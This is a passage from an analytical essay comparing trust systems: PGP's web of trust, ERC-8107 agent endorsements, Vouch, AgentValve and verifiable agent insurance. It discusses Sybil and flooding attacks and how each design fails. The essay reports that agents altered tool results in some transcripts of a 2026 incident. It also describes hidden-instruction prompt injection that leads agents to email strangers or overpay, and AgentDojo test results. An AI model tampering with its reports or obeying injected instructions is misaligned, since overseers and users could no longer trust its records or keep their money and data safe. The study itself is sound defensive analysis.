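The core's dependence on a few well-connected signers is less clear. *Macro- and micro-structure of trust networks*, an earlier study, found that the core broke apart faster than a comparable random network when the most-signed keys were removed. By 2009 it was sturdier. Ulrich and colleagues removed the 240 best-connected keys and still had a core of about 40,000 keys; they had to remove about 5,000 to halve it. Removing three organizations that had signed keys in bulk left 42,455 keys. Chains of signatures would therefore survive the loss of a few signers, but these tests don't show whether those signers had checked anyone properly.

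*A certificate-poisoning-resistant protocol for the synchronization of Web of Trust networks* (Wolf Iszaevich, 2025) reports more recent figures, from November 2018. The servers then held 5.2 million keys, of which 84% had no signature from anyone but their owner and only about 5% had signatures from three or more other people. The core had grown to about 60,000 keys, but its share of all keys had fallen from 1.6% to about 1.1%. Many of the keys outside the core were forgotten or expired, so the core's share among active users was probably higher. The paper cites an estimate that OpenPGP had about 550,000 active users that year.

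Software developers still commonly use PGP keys, but mostly to sign code, which doesn't require people to sign each other's keys. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined signatures on commits, which are recorded changes to code, and counted 583,360 personal keys and 2,651 shared keys. The shared keys accounted for 97.6% of the links between keys and authors. The best-known shared key is GitHub's own, which signs changes that users make through its website. *DKVE* (2026), a proposal for checking keys in messaging apps, concludes that few people took part in the web of trust and that only a small subset of keys could benefit fully from it.

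### Careless signers and confusing software

Signers had little reason to be careful. *Public Key Infrastructure based on Authentication of Media Attestments* (2013) points out that a common measure of a key's trustworthiness was its average distance from all other keys. People could improve their standing by signing as many keys as possible, and they could sign more by checking less. An impostor who got a signature from one of these careless signers would also look well connected. AgentVouch has a similar weakness, because its vouchers earn more by backing popular authors than by checking them.

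People signed many keys at "keysigning parties", often held at conferences. Ulrich and colleagues used several methods to divide the core into communities. With one method, the signatures in about 40% of communities were made within 30 days of each other, which would be consistent with people signing at the same event. This pattern was much less common with another method.

The software also made mistakes easy. A full fingerprint has 40 characters, so people often identified a key by its last eight. To show the risk, two programmers made a fake of every key in the core with the same last eight characters, and copied the pattern of signatures between the real keys. Anyone who searched for a friend's key by those eight characters could find two keys with the same name, apparently signed by the same people. Following a chain of signatures from one's own key would have exposed the fake, but the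 programmers observed that people often skipped this step because it was complicated.

Old keys were another problem. The servers never deleted anything, and by December 2009 they held 417,163 expired keys and 100,071 that their owners had revoked. News that a key was no longer safe could take 15 to 30 hours to reach every server. Hansen (2026) explains in *Questions about web of trust, new keys* that owners can sign a new key with the old one, which gives people who trusted the old key a reason to trust the new one. But he acknowledges that the web of trust needs constant upkeep.

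The signatures also exposed people's social ties, because anyone could download a dated record of who had signed whose key. An attacker could use that record to work out whose name would persuade a particular victim.

### How unwanted signatures broke the key servers

The main network of key servers let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key. In June 2019, attackers used throwaway identities to add nearly 150,000 signatures to each of the keys of Robert Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two prominent members of the OpenPGP community. Their keys grew to tens of megabytes, while a well-connected person's key had usually taken up a few hundred kilobytes at most. GnuPG became extremely slow or damaged its own records when it tried to load them. The victims couldn't remove the signatures. A new key would avoid the problem but start with no signatures from their friends.

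There had been warnings. Gillmor, in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, describes an earlier attack that added about 5,000 signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer. Hansen admitted in PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust* that people had known about problems with the servers' design for well over a decade.

Not everyone depended on these servers. A participant in the GnuPG discussion worried that attackers could stop work on the Linux kernel by flooding its developers' keys. Ryabitsev (2019) doubted this in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* because he didn't think kernel developers regularly refreshed their keys from the servers.

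People mostly responded by giving up on sharing signatures publicly. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to get keys from each owner's e-mail domain instead of from the servers. A new server, keys.openpgp.org, removed other people's signatures and published a name and address only after the owner confirmed the address by e-mail. This stopped the flooding, but people could no longer use the server to follow a chain of signatures.

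Wolf Iszaevich proposes a better compromise, in which the key's owner must approve each signature before a server publishes it. The software behind keys.openpgp.org supported such approvals by January 2021. Approval stops unwanted endorsements but not false ones from accounts the owner controls. It would still be useful on AgentVouch, where authors apparently can't refuse a voucher.

Meanwhile, the old network shrank. Wolf Iszaevich's scans often reached 300 to 600 servers in early 2019 but fewer than 100 in 2020. In June 2021, the network's operators retired the shared address that many programs used to find a server, and the number dropped sharply again.

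### Communities where signing worked

Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, got more from the web of trust than most. In July 2003, just before a large keysigning at the project's conference, a member measured how well its developers' keys were connected. *Are you strongly connected?* (2003) describes the goal as a chain of signatures between every pair of developers, with as few steps as possible.

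It probably helped that developers met in person, worked on the same project and had a continuing use for each other's keys. Debian also curates its own collection of keys, so an outsider can't join by creating fake identities to vouch for them. The project has since adopted the system for fetching keys from a domain, but it still uses traditional key servers to build its web of trust.

Hansen says the most common use of the web of trust today is probably within companies. A central authority signs every employee's key, and staff software accepts any key with that signature. Software projects can similarly use a master key to sign a separate key for each release. In both cases, someone recognizable is responsible for the list of trusted keys, and users need only a short chain of signatures. This fits Ulrich and colleagues' conclusion that the web worked best over short distances and among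 people who signed often.

### ERC-8107: PGP's trust levels for agents

ERC-8107, a proposed Ethereum standard that was still changing in October 2026, adapts this model to AI agents. It identifies agents by names from ENS, a service that links readable names such as alice.eth to blockchain accounts. The organizer of a joint task chooses a gatekeeper, and other agents can take part if a chain of endorsements leads from the gatekeeper to them.

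Whoever controls a name can sign endorsements from it, at either a marginal or a full level of trust. The other two levels are "unknown", for agents with no record, and "none", for withdrawn endorsements. Denial is separate from all four. Suppose Alice is the gatekeeper and has to decide what to do about Bob:

| Alice's action | Effect on her own decisions |
|---|---|
| Endorse Bob | She accepts Bob, and chains can continue through him |
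| Withdraw the endorsement | She removes her direct link, but Bob can still qualify through other people |
| Deny Bob | She rejects any chain that includes Bob, whoever else endorses him |

Denial is an improvement in emergencies. If Alice learns that a thief controls Bob's name, she can exclude it immediately without persuading everyone else to withdraw their endorsements, though other gatekeepers have to deny the name themselves. But denial blocks only the name, not the account behind it, so the same agent can return under a second name that already has endorsements.

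Withdrawing trust also doesn't cancel endorsements that Alice has signed but nobody has submitted. Anyone who holds such an endorsement of Bob can submit it after she withdraws and restore her trust in him, so she has to cancel her outstanding signatures separately.

Each endorsement can have a scope, such as finance or gaming. This partly answers neilbrown's objection, because Alice can trust Bob with trades without trusting him with anything else. But ERC-8107 uses a single trust level for both how well Bob trades and how well he judges other traders. If Alice endorses him because he trades well, chains of trust can also pass through him to any trader he endorses. PGP users, by contrast, could confirm someone's key without relying on that person to introduce others.

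ERC-8107 also uses a different checking rule. It checks one chain at a time, and every link must reach a minimum trust level. By default, a chain can have up to five links and marginal trust is enough. In the earlier example, Carol's marginal signature alone couldn't make Grace's key valid, but it would be enough to admit Grace under ERC-8107's default.

This matters a lot if marginal endorsers are unreliable. If each endorsement has an 80% chance of being sound, three independent endorsers would all be wrong 0.8% of the time, but a chain of five would be completely sound only 33% of the time. Organizers can require full trust at every link, allow fewer links, or write their own rule requiring several separate chains. They can also name up to ten "anchors", such as well-known auditors, and require the chain to pass through at least one of them.

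Checking a single chain protects against flooding. An applicant supplies the chain, and the contract reads only the records it needs, so 150,000 junk endorsements wouldn't slow the check down. Fake names that endorse only one another can't get past a gatekeeper either. But one careless endorser close to the gatekeeper could let in many of them, because ERC-8107 doesn't limit how many agents one endorser can admit.

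### Is the model "proven"?

ERC-8107 describes the web of trust as "proven over 25+ years of deployment" and says it solves the problem of trusting unknown agents without a central registrar. OpenPGP has lasted, and many people have used it successfully with colleagues, but a core with about 1% of keys is poor evidence that the web of trust works between strangers.

ERC-8107 also leaves out or changes much of what PGP users tested. According to its section on differences from OpenPGP, it doesn't combine marginal endorsements, and it relies on ENS to establish who controls a name. PGP signatures were only for establishing that control, whereas ERC-8107 endorsements concern whether an agent is trustworthy. PGP users also kept their opinions of each other's checks private. ERC-8107 makes endorsements and denials public, so an agent may hesitate to deny a business partner.

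### When the name changes hands

PGP signatures apply to a particular key. Someone who takes over Bob's old e-mail address doesn't get his private key, so they can't use his signatures. Under ERC-8107, the name is the identity, so whoever takes it over inherits every endorsement it has received and gains control of those it has given.

This lets people buy trust. Suppose an honest author retires and sells a well-endorsed name for $2,000. The buyer can present the same endorsements, although nobody who signed them has heard of the buyer. If the name belongs to a gatekeeper with no required anchors, the buyer can also admit any agent they like.

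Endorsements can also change hands without a sale, because someone who registers another owner's expired ENS name inherits the endorsements that point to it. The contract can't detect this. ERC-8107 advises organizers to search the registration records themselves and ignore endorsements made before the latest registration. That check catches lapsed names but not ordinary sales, and no single record shows every change of control.

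For high-stakes uses, ERC-8107 recommends that endorsements expire within 90 days. This limits the damage, but a thief who buys a name needs far less time than that. Someone who endorsed 25 agents would also have to sign about 100 renewals a year, and would probably stop checking most of them. Canceling endorsements automatically whenever a name changed hands would be safer, but according to the standard, the current version of ENS doesn't give the contract enough information even to detect a new registration.

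### Vouch: a list of approved contributors

In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a much simpler system for open-source projects. In *Vouch*, Willison (2026) explains that the system responds to a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Pull requests used to take some effort to write, but now a person can generate one in moments, and a maintainer still has to read it.

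A project that uses Vouch keeps a list of approved and "denounced" contributors. An automated check on GitHub can close pull requests from anyone who isn't approved. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, only people with permission to change the project's code can approve or denounce someone, and approved contributors can't approve others. This avoids long chains of vouching within a project.

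Approval is designed to mean little. In Hashimoto's projects, newcomers can get it by introducing themselves and describing what they want to contribute, though other projects can set stricter rules. Someone might talk their way into approval, but that only lets them submit code, which a reviewer still has to accept. This makes Vouch safer than a marketplace endorsement that leads users to run a skill without reading it.

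Vouch is weak because an AI agent can write a friendly introduction as easily as a pull request, and someone whom a project denounces can open another GitHub account. It probably filters out people who make no effort, which may be enough for a project whose main problem is a large number of careless contributions.

Projects can also share their lists, which raises the question of transitive trust again. If 50 projects each have an independent 2% chance of approving a particular spammer, and a new project accepts anyone on any of their lists, the spammer has a 64% chance of getting in by applying to all 50. Sharing denouncements could also let one maintainer's grudge shut a newcomer out of dozens of projects. Requiring approvals from two or three projects would make it harder for spammers to get in, and treating other projects' denouncements only as a reason to look more closely would limit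 the harm from grudges.

Hashimoto says he uses Vouch for his own projects, but neither Willison nor It's FOSS reports how many others have adopted it or whether it has reduced junk submissions.

### What money would and wouldn't repair

Staking money would probably work best for the narrow claim in a PGP signature, that a key belongs to the person named on it. An adjudicator can often establish whether that is true, and checking takes little time. Suppose a careful check takes $5 worth of time and reduces the risk of certifying an impostor by 2 percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that someone proves a mistake. A $500 stake would make the check worthwhile, compared with $20,000 for the $200 code review in the earlier example.

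But volunteers would sign far fewer keys. Someone who signed 50 at a conference would have to lock up $25,000, which would cost $1,250 a year at 5% interest. Signers would need to charge for each signature, making signatures harder to get for people without money. Debian got useful signatures without stakes or fees because its members already had reasons to care about each other's identities.

Stakes would be a clumsy way to stop flooding. If each signature required a refundable $1 deposit, an attacker could add 150,000 signatures for only about $625 a month in interest. Requiring the key owner to approve each signature stops the attack completely and costs much less.

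A stake would give endorsers a reason to watch for the sale of a name they had endorsed, but those who noticed a sale too late could end up paying for a stranger's theft. Endorsements should therefore end when a name changes hands, even if they are staked. Stakes would also make exposed social ties more sensitive, since attackers could see who had staked money on whom.

Nor would money make a good programmer a good judge of other people, or tell Alice anything about an agent three steps away.

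Vouch might benefit from requiring a small deposit that contributors lose if they submit junk. But students and other unpaid contributors would be the first to leave, and maintainers who kept forfeited deposits would profit from rejecting honest work. Financial rewards can also attract junk. The software project cURL ended its cash rewards for security reports after AI-generated reports overwhelmed it.

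A marketplace for agents could borrow PGP's distinction between identity and trust by asking for two separate endorsements. One voucher could stake a small amount on the claim that a named company controls an agent. Another, with the skill to inspect the agent's code, could stake more on the claim that a specific version doesn't steal.

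## AgentValve: limiting how much trust a vouch can carry

PGP users can choose whose signatures to rely on, but they get only a yes or no about a stranger's key. Someone about to pay a stranger also needs to know how much money is safe to send. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which AI agents trust each other up to a dollar limit. An agent can pay a stranger only if a chain of trust connects them, with enough unused trust on every link to cover the payment.

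### A limit on losses instead of a score

A seller's score of 95 out of 100 stays the same whether buyers have $10 at risk or $1 million. AgentValve builds on *Bazaar*, a 2011 paper by Post, Shah and Mislove. *Bazaar* describes an eBay user who created 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. On ERC-8004, a fake rating of an AI agent can cost less than a cent.

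In AgentValve, honest agents' unsettled payments to a dishonest group can't exceed the total trust that honest agents have extended to it. Suppose Alice and Dan are the only honest agents who have extended trust to a dishonest group of four agents, and each has extended $10. Every payment from an honest agent to the group has to cross one of these two trust links, and it ties up an equal amount of trust on that link. Once honest agents have $20 in unsettled payments to the group, both links are full and the next payment fails.

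Even if the group created 10,000 identities that trusted each other for $1,000 apiece, honest agents couldn't send it more than $20 at once. Trust inside the group only helps a payment that has already crossed one of the two links. Mathematicians call the links that separate two parts of a network a cut, and the flow between the parts can't exceed the cut's total capacity. By contrast, a marketplace that let buyers send $20 to every well-rated seller would expose $200,000 to the same 10,000 identities.

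The argument holds for any division of the network into honest and dishonest parts, so nobody has to identify the dishonest agents.

### Following one payment

Suppose Alice trusts Bob for $20, Bob trusts Carol for $10, and Alice wants to buy something from Carol for $5. A program finds the route from Alice through Bob to Carol, and a smart contract checks it. The contract then sends Alice's $5 straight to Carol and reserves $5 of trust on both links. Until Alice gives feedback, other payments can use only the remaining $15 of trust from Alice to Bob and $5 from Bob to Carol. If one route had too little trust, Alice could split the payment across several.

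The trust that remains depends on Alice's feedback:

| Alice's feedback | Alice's trust in Bob | Bob's trust in Carol | Alice's direct trust in Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $20 | $10 | $5 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | $20 | $10 | None |
| Negative | $15 | $5 | None |

Bob is in effect vouching for Carol, and his stake is other agents' trust in him. If Carol cheats and Alice reports it, Bob loses $5 of Alice's trust, which he might have needed to sell her something himself. But he loses no money, and Alice doesn't get her $5 back.

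Alice also loses by reporting the fraud, because she can now send $5 less through Bob. Neutral feedback would not have reduced that amount. Post and colleagues, who devised these feedback rules, point out that this discourages false complaints. It also discourages true ones, since an agent that cared only about keeping its own routes open would never report a thief. AgentValve therefore depends on honest agents giving accurate feedback against their own interest.

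Because no one trusts newcomers at first, AgentValve relies on a few preselected agents called TrustRoots. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee, and a TrustRoot extends it the same amount of trust, up to a budget. A thief who paid $100 to join could put at most $100 of buyers' money at risk at a time through that grant, so stealing it once would only recover the fee. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot that already trusts the seller.

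### When dishonest buyers use up honest agents' trust

AgentValve has no adjudicator. The buyer alone decides whether a sale was good, which saves money but lets a dishonest buyer destroy trust between honest agents by falsely reporting that a sale was bad.

An attacker who wants to destroy trust between honest agents first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest agent and leaving positive feedback. Suppose it pays $100. It can then send a $100 payment along a chain and report it as bad, which permanently removes $100 of trust from every link. If AgentValve allows at most five links per chain, the first is the attacker's own and the other four can connect honest agents, so the attack destroys at most $400 of honest agents' trust for the first $100 paid. In general, if chains have at most H links, the attacker can destroy at most H − 1 dollars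 of that trust for each dollar it pays honest agents.

Zhang and colleagues note that a stricter count gives a lower bound. To damage four honest links, the attacker must also send the second $100 to an honest agent, so it spends $200 to destroy $400. It could keep the second $100 by sending it to another of its own accounts, but then the fifth link leads out of the honest part of the network, and the attacker spends $100 to destroy $300 across three honest links.

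The attack may still be cheap, because the attacker can use what it bought with the first $100 or get a refund, and a refund doesn't cancel the trust the purchase created.

A buyer can also block honest agents without destroying any trust. It makes a payment, which reserves trust, then withholds feedback until the deadline and reserves the same trust again. If the buyer sends the payments to its own second account, it loses little more than transaction fees. Shorter chains reduce how much trust each payment ties up, but Zhang and colleagues leave a fuller defense to future work.

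### What the 2026 tests measured

Zhang and colleagues built a working prototype and ran it on a local copy of Ethereum's software. To model a realistic network, they used Ethereum transactions between owners of ERC-8004 agents from January 29 to August 2, 2026. After removing failed transactions, transfers to oneself and the like, they had 12,527 payments between 1,055 owners. They treated each payment as a purchase that satisfied the buyer and created trust, though some may have been something else, such as one person moving money between two accounts.

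They then marked five parts of this network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The money at risk stayed at the limit set by the cut. Under two simple scoring rules, the money at risk instead grew in proportion to the number of fake identities. Both results are expected, since the first follows from the proof and the second from how they set up the scoring rules, so the test mainly confirms that the software does what the theory requires.

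The depletion test was more informative. In an artificial network where every link had the same capacity, attackers using 16-link chains destroyed $15 of trust per dollar, the most the simpler bound allows. In the Ethereum network, the average peaked at only $3.60, with chains of up to eight links, because honest agents' links were often too small to carry the attacker's whole payment.

A payment over a single link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, and leaving feedback added roughly $0.01 to $0.07. Zhang and colleagues expect single-link payments to be common, because 87% of the transfers in their data went to someone the sender had already paid. A payment over an eight-link chain cost about $0.11 to $0.56. These fees are small for a $50 purchase but not for most payments agents make. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 million x402 payments and found a median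 of one cent. AgentValve would need a much cheaper blockchain to protect payments that small.

The larger problem was that many agents couldn't pay each other at all, because a chain of trust existed for only 1.8% of the possible buyer-seller pairs in the Ethereum network. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between owners who did have a chain. AgentValve allowed 50 of them when it could use several chains at once, each up to ten links long. Another 44 couldn't go through under any settings because the network didn't contain enough trust.

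AgentValve did much better in artificial networks, where it allowed 98–100% of payments when each could use at least two chains of up to ten links. But every agent in those networks had six outgoing links of fairly similar size, while agents in the Ethereum data had an average of 1.5, and their sizes were very unequal. The artificial networks were also much sturdier. Removing the most important 1% of links disconnected 36% of the connected pairs in the Ethereum network but only 0.5% in an artificial one with 2,048 agents. A market that grew around a few popular sellers might stay fragile even when large.

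Neither kind of network contained real buyers deciding whom to trust. The tests can't show how often honest agents would be fooled, whether they would report fraud before the deadline, or how thieves would adapt.

### Earlier systems with real users

Older systems based on the same idea provide some evidence about how people behave. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) used limits on flow through a network to decide which encryption keys to accept. In November 1999, Levien launched Advogato, a website where free-software developers certified one another's standing.

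Advogato gave a few starting accounts a large capacity, such as 800 units, and less to accounts further from them. Each accepted account used one unit and could pass the rest to people it had certified. If an attacker tricked someone with a capacity of 50 into certifying a fake account, at most 49 fakes could get in that way. Levien (2002) reports in *Attack resistant trust metrics* that the site had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or abuse, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

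Ruderman's *A comparison of two trust metrics* (2004) identifies a flaw in Advogato's proof. An account's capacity depended on its distance from the starting accounts, and an attacker could shorten that distance. In one example, the attacker tricks one well-placed user and 400 users on the edge of the network. The proof seems to limit the attacker to 399 fake accounts. But the well-placed user's certification brings the other 400 users closer to the starting accounts, which raises their capacities enough to let in 9,999 fake accounts. AgentValve avoids this flaw because the trust on a link comes from payments and grants, regardless of the agent's position in the network.

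Ruderman also describes a problem that better mathematics wouldn't have fixed. Someone opened an account as "rms", the initials free-software leader Richard Stallman is known by, and 288 users gave it the highest certification although it wasn't his. One of them suspected that it was fake and certified it as a tribute. Advogato also used certifications to choose which diaries to show people, so users had a reason to certify entertaining writers whether or not they were trustworthy. A later chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, concludes that Advogato's methods met their goals but that a method's assumptions need to match how people use it.

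SumUp, described in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009), applied the same principle to online voting. It usually limited an attacker to about one fake vote for each trust link from an honest user, however many accounts the attacker had. In tests on real social networks, it still counted more than 90% of honest votes. When Tran and colleagues applied it to past votes on the news site Digg, it flagged hundreds of "popular" articles as suspicious. They checked a sample by hand and judged that at least half showed strong evidence of fake accounts.

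Bazaar assigned money values to the links. Post and colleagues simulated it with 90 days of British eBay data covering about 8.9 million pieces of feedback. They estimate that it would have flagged £164,791 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of such sales by value. It would also have wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of good sales, depending on the category. They measured the false flags only among users with at least five transactions, who were the easiest to connect. Still, the contrast with the agent network, where half of the test payments failed, suggests that this approach needs a busy market.

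Bazaar also let people vouch for friends who had just joined by creating links to them. Anyone who vouched for a friend would lose some of their own links if that friend cheated buyers. Newcomers without friends could deposit money instead, which they would forfeit if they cheated buyers.

### Who starts the chain, and how freely trust spreads

A system like this needs at least one trusted starting point. Traupman cites a proof that Sybil attacks can defeat any reputation system that relies only on the pattern of links between participants. Ruderman explains that an attacker could create a double of every user and copy every link between users, and the software would have no way to tell the copy from the original.

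A dishonest TrustRoot would leave new buyers unprotected, because a buyer's first purchase can go through a TrustRoot that the buyer has extended no trust to. The TrustRoot could use fake purchases to build up unlimited trust in an accomplice, and no honest agent's limit would apply to the accomplice's sales to newcomers.

Ramji and colleagues avoid TrustRoots by starting from sellers that each buyer already pays. Their method rates new sellers higher if their customers also spend money with the buyer's existing sellers, so faking a high rating takes real spending. In a simulated attack on 813 buyers, pushing a fake seller to the top of everyone's list cost $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. Doing the same in an ordinary recommendation system that counted shared customers cost $358. But fooling only the biggest spender, who had spent $12,612, cost $291. The method assumes that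 the buyer's existing sellers are honest, and it can't help a buyer who has none. It also only ranks sellers and doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting the top one.

AgentValve's limit is useful only if honest agents extend trust sparingly, and its rules make that difficult. Every purchase that satisfies the buyer adds its full price to the buyer's trust in the seller, so a popular author could eventually steal about as much as their skill had earned.

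Like ERC-8107, AgentValve doesn't separate trust in someone's work from trust in their judgement of others. For example, after paying Bob $20 for a good translation, Alice can send up to $20 through him to sellers he has bought from.

The limit also caps the money at risk at one time, not total losses. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, AgentValve treats their silence as neutral feedback and makes the trust available again. With a one-week deadline, a group with $20 of trust could steal $20 every week, or $1,040 in a year. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice but would keep honest agents' trust unavailable for longer.

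### When a tool can do more harm than its price

AgentValve treats the price of a purchase as the most a buyer can lose. That is roughly true when an agent pays for a translation that never arrives, but a buyer can lose far more than the price on a skill that can read files or use a bank account.

Suppose the dishonest group from the first example sells a skill for $5, and each copy can empty a $5,000 account. The $20 limit allows four sales at once, so buyers could lose $20,000 from their accounts. If the skill cost one cent, the same limit would allow 2,000 sales and $10 million in losses. A free skill wouldn't involve a payment, so AgentValve wouldn't check it.

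Harm that shows up late makes this worse. Buyers of a skill that secretly copied their passwords would leave positive feedback, which would increase the trust available to the thief before anyone discovered the theft.

If AgentValve reserved trust equal to the possible loss instead of the price, it would block almost every sale. The $5 skill would need $5,000 of unused trust between buyer and seller, but the median link in the Ethereum network was worth only about $12. Someone would also have to estimate the possible loss in advance, which is hard for stolen passwords or private files.

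A spending cap would be more practical here too. With a cap of $50, AgentValve could reserve $50 to cover any money lost, but the reserve would not cover the contents of any files the skill could read.

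## Verifiable agent insurance: proving a breach so that a bond can be paid

AgentValve lets the buyer alone decide whether a sale was good. This is tolerable because a bad review takes no money from the seller, but taking someone's bond requires better evidence. If nobody can prove a breach, the size of the bond hardly matters, because the author's expected loss is the stake multiplied by the chance of proof.

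The company that runs an agent usually keeps the logs, so a user with a complaint has to get the evidence from the party they are accusing. The agent's own account may be unreliable too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, by Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, cites an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident in which agents altered what their tools had returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Hua and colleagues propose that an agent's author fund a bond in advance and keep logs that the author can't secretly change. Their design is an author bond with rules for proving a claim and, despite its name, doesn't pool risk as insurance does.

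### From a promise to a payment

In the paper's main example, a company promises that its email assistant will write only to people on an approved list. The company chooses a short program that checks the log for emails to anyone else. It then deposits a reserve of 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, in a smart contract and sets a payout of 0.1 ETH per breach. The contract stores fingerprints of the rule and the list, so the company can't change either without registering a new promise.

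1. A user starts a session. Recording software notes every tool the assistant uses, with the inputs and results.
2. After each entry, the recorder signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user's software. It also announces each action in advance and waits for the user's software to save the announcement.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim, usually within 30 days of the session's end, and posts a challenge bond. The contract sets aside 0.1 ETH from the reserve.
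4. The company has three days to give the log to a verifier, an independent adjudicator that checks the log against the fingerprints and runs the rule.
5. If the rule finds a breach, or the log is missing or altered, the user gets 0.1 ETH and the challenge bond back. Otherwise the company keeps the challenge bond.

Hua and colleagues filed 16 test claims for tiny sums on Base's main network. In two of them, the company had deleted a forbidden action from the log before committing it to the blockchain, and only the user who had a signed fingerprint won the claim. Filing a claim cost about half a cent in fees, and the verdict cost less.

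If software can check afterwards whether a rule was broken, it could often have enforced the rule beforehand. For example, the company could block emails to strangers. The reserve gives the company a reason to do this and users a reason to believe that it does.

All users of the assistant share one reserve, which can pay only ten claims in total. Later claimants have to wait until someone adds money, and the prototype does not tie the size of the reserve to the number of users.

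### How many violations the rules caught

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether agents can be tricked by malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. τ³-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench simulates office work. The last two didn't record which policies an agent had broken, so the researchers had three AI models label 388 runs and used the majority verdict.

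They checked each benchmark's existing logs, then changed the software for τ³-bench and ClawsBench to record more. The table combines results across the models tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with better records | False alarms in runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | Not tested | 16 of 194 |
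| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51, rising to 5 with better records |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7%, rising to 7.4% with better records |

AgentDojo raises the overall rates a lot. On the other two benchmarks together, the rules caught 18% of violating runs with the original records and 59% with better ones. AgentDojo's attacks often leave an obvious trace, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account. At least one rule also looked for the benchmark's own phishing link, which a real company couldn't have known in advance.

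If the chance of proving a breach were only 18%, an author's bond and reputation would have to be worth more than five times the gain from cheating to deter it, and even more if some users never noticed the breach.

Most of the missed violations depended on what the agent or customer had said in conversation. For example, τ³-bench requires the agent to get a customer's confirmation before changing an order, but the customer may give it in a chat message that the rules can't interpret. The researchers added a tool for approving an exact action, and rules that checked these approvals caught violations in 136 runs. Even with better records, the rules missed violations in 81 runs in which someone would have had to work out whether the agent's statements came from the customer, came from its tools or had no source.

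Fifteen of the 22 false alarms involved permission that the user had given only in ordinary language. In one AgentDojo task, for example, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplies her address, but the rule reports a breach because the address isn't on the approved list. In the other seven false alarms, the policy was ambiguous or the rule was too literal. One agent checked two chat channels before archiving them, but the rule accepted only a different kind of check.

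The labels are uncertain. Two people reviewed 30 runs from each benchmark, and the AI majority agreed with them on 27 runs from τ³-bench and 24 from ClawsBench. In the ClawsBench sample, the people found five violations, and the AI models found only one of them.

### Why testing every session would mostly pay the wrong people

The 6.7% false-positive rate is the share of clean runs in which a rule reported a breach. The share of reported breaches that were false can be much higher when real breaches are rare.

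They weren't rare in these tests. The two models tested on τ³-bench broke a policy in 274 of 327 runs. But suppose a better agent breaks its promise in 2% of sessions. Since the verifier needs only about a third of a second to check a log with 10,000 entries, a marketplace might decide to test them all. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would contain a violation and 980 wouldn't:

- The rules would catch about 13 of the 20 violations (63.6%).
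- They would also report about 66 breaches in the 980 clean sessions (6.7%).

About one reported breach in six would be real. At $100 per report, the reserve would pay $1,300 for real breaches and $6,600 to users whose agent had kept its promise. Better records would raise the numbers to about 16 real breaches and 72 false reports.

Waiting for users to complain changes the result. Suppose 12 of the 20 affected users notice the breach and file a claim, and 20 other users file because they wrongly suspect one. If the rules are as accurate for these cases as for the rest, they uphold about eight of the valid claims and one of the mistaken ones. But the other eight affected users never file, and about four who do file lose their challenge bond despite being right.

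The challenge bond also discourages people from filing at random. Someone who filed after every session would win about 7.9% of the time, so with a $100 payout, a $9 bond would make this unprofitable. But a bond above about $22 would put off real victims whose valid complaints have only an 18% chance of success, because they would lose money on average by filing.

A bond doesn't stop people from exploiting harmless requests that they know cause false alarms. The same log always produces the same verdict, so a user could ask the assistant to email the user's own second address, then file a claim and expect to win every time. Human review of upheld claims would catch this but would make small claims expensive to settle.

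### Users who provoke a breach

A user can also trick an agent into a real breach, for example by giving it a document with hidden instructions to email a stranger. Hua and colleagues would pay such claims, because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to make it break them. That makes sense for a company buying an agent that outsiders will attack, but less sense when the attacker is the user who would receive the payout.

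Suppose a trick works one time in five, each session costs $1 and the payout is $100. The user spends an average of $5 to win $100. They file a challenge only when the trick works, so they risk no challenge bond on the failures. The contract allows one payout per promise in each session, but a user can open many sessions. Ten successes would empty the email company's reserve, and genuine victims would have to wait.

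Capping payouts at proven losses, as Moonbeam proposes, would remove the profit. A company could instead use a separate fund to pay people who find weaknesses, which would at least protect the money meant for victims.

Authors could recover their own reserve in the same way. The researchers point out that an author who did this would lose their reputation, but one who is about to leave the market may not care.

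### What the design takes for granted

The log is reliable only if the recorder works properly. Hua and colleagues assume that the agent's author installs it correctly, that the agent can't tamper with it, and that the verifier is honest. An author who plans to steal has little reason to record the theft faithfully, so the design mostly suits honest companies whose agents make mistakes. If a skill runs on the user's own computer, the user might control the recorder and could invent a breach.

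The recorder also captures only what a tool reports. If a skill runs a script that copies passwords, the log may show a single command but not what the script did. A rule could require the user to approve that command, but the user might approve it without understanding it.

The rules also have to be objective. The paper considers nine real incidents, including one in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about $450,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A rule capping payments could have identified that breach. But no rule in the system could establish whether another agent had defamed a software maintainer who rejected its code.

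### Faults that blockchains punish automatically

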